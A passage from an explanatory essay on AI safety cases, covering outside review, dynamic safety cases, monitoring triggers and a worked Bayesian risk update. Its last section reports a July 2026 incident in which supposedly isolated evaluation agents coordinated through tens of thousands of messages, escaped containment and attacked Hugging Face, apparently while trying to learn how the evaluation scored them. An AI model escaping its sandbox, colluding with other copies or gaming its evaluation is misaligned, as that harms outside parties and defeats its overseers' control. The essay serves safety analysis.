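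The other remedy is outside review. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group uses both to assess the remaining risk and advise leaders on deployment. Separate reports make it easier to see which safeguards the conclusion depends on. But the advisers work within the company, so they may share its assumptions and its interest in releasing the model. Outside reviewers need enough access to run their own tests, because a reviewer who sees only evidence chosen by the developer will pick up some of the developer's bias.

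### Keeping the estimate current

A risk estimate describes a system at one moment. Feakins and colleagues therefore want developers to maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. They criticize much of the work on AI for focusing on the decision to deploy.

At the Fukushima nuclear plant, new evidence did not lead to adequate protection in time. Rae and colleagues report that the plant's designers had prepared for a 5.7-meter tsunami, but later modeling suggested that a 15.7-meter one was credible. The wave that caused the 2011 accident was about 14 meters high.

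Cârlan and colleagues propose a partly automated way to keep AI safety cases up to date in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in the argument and monitor them after release. If an indicator crosses its limit, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide how to revise the case. The method comes from work on self-driving cars, and they demonstrate it on a cyber safety case.

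For the invented case, the developer could set these triggers:

- The system gets a new model, a new tool or a new group of users.
- A capability test exceeds the highest score that the risk model assumed.
- The number of attempted attacks doubles.
- Someone gets past a safeguard in a way that the testers had not tried.
- An isolated environment fails, at this company or at another that uses a similar design.

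Indicators work best for parts of the argument that produce frequent data, such as the number of dangerous requests that reach the second filter. A catastrophe with a yearly probability of one in a million won't produce such data. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument still has to be right, particularly for the most severe risks, because a developer can't rely on correcting it after a disaster.

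### What the Hugging Face incident tested

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI cyber evaluation that was meant to be isolated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and an investigation by METR published the same month provide a rare test of assumptions that a safety case might make about containment:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents in a test can't affect outside systems | They attacked another company |
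| Copies of a model act independently | About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| The developer notices quickly | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on July 20, a week after the attack ended |
| Only a model with harmful goals would break out | METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them |

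The third row matters for any plan that depends on a fast response. Barrett and colleagues' example allows one day to detect a new type of attack, and a reviewer who knew about this incident would ask for evidence that one day is realistic. The second row is a reason to calculate the risk for a whole group of agents instead of multiplying one agent's risk.

The incident doesn't show how often containment fails, because nobody has published how many comparable evaluations stayed contained. The agents were also working on hacking tasks, so the failure rate could be quite different for a customer-service system.

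Even so, one failure can change an estimate substantially. Suppose the developer in the invented case gave a 90% chance that isolation fails in 1 of every 1,000 major tests and a 10% chance that it fails in 1 of every 10. The average failure rate was about 1.1%, close to the cap of 1%. If isolation then fails once in the first ten tests, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 81%, and the average failure rate to about 8%.

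If any failure of isolation would lead to a catastrophe when the risk model is wrong, the developer has to replace the cap with this 8%. The total then rises from 0.00011 to about 0.0008, eight times the threshold. The developer should find every other claim that depends on the same isolation, which is much easier if the safety case links each figure to its evidence. The developer can't use the old cap for any of these claims until new tests support a lower figure.
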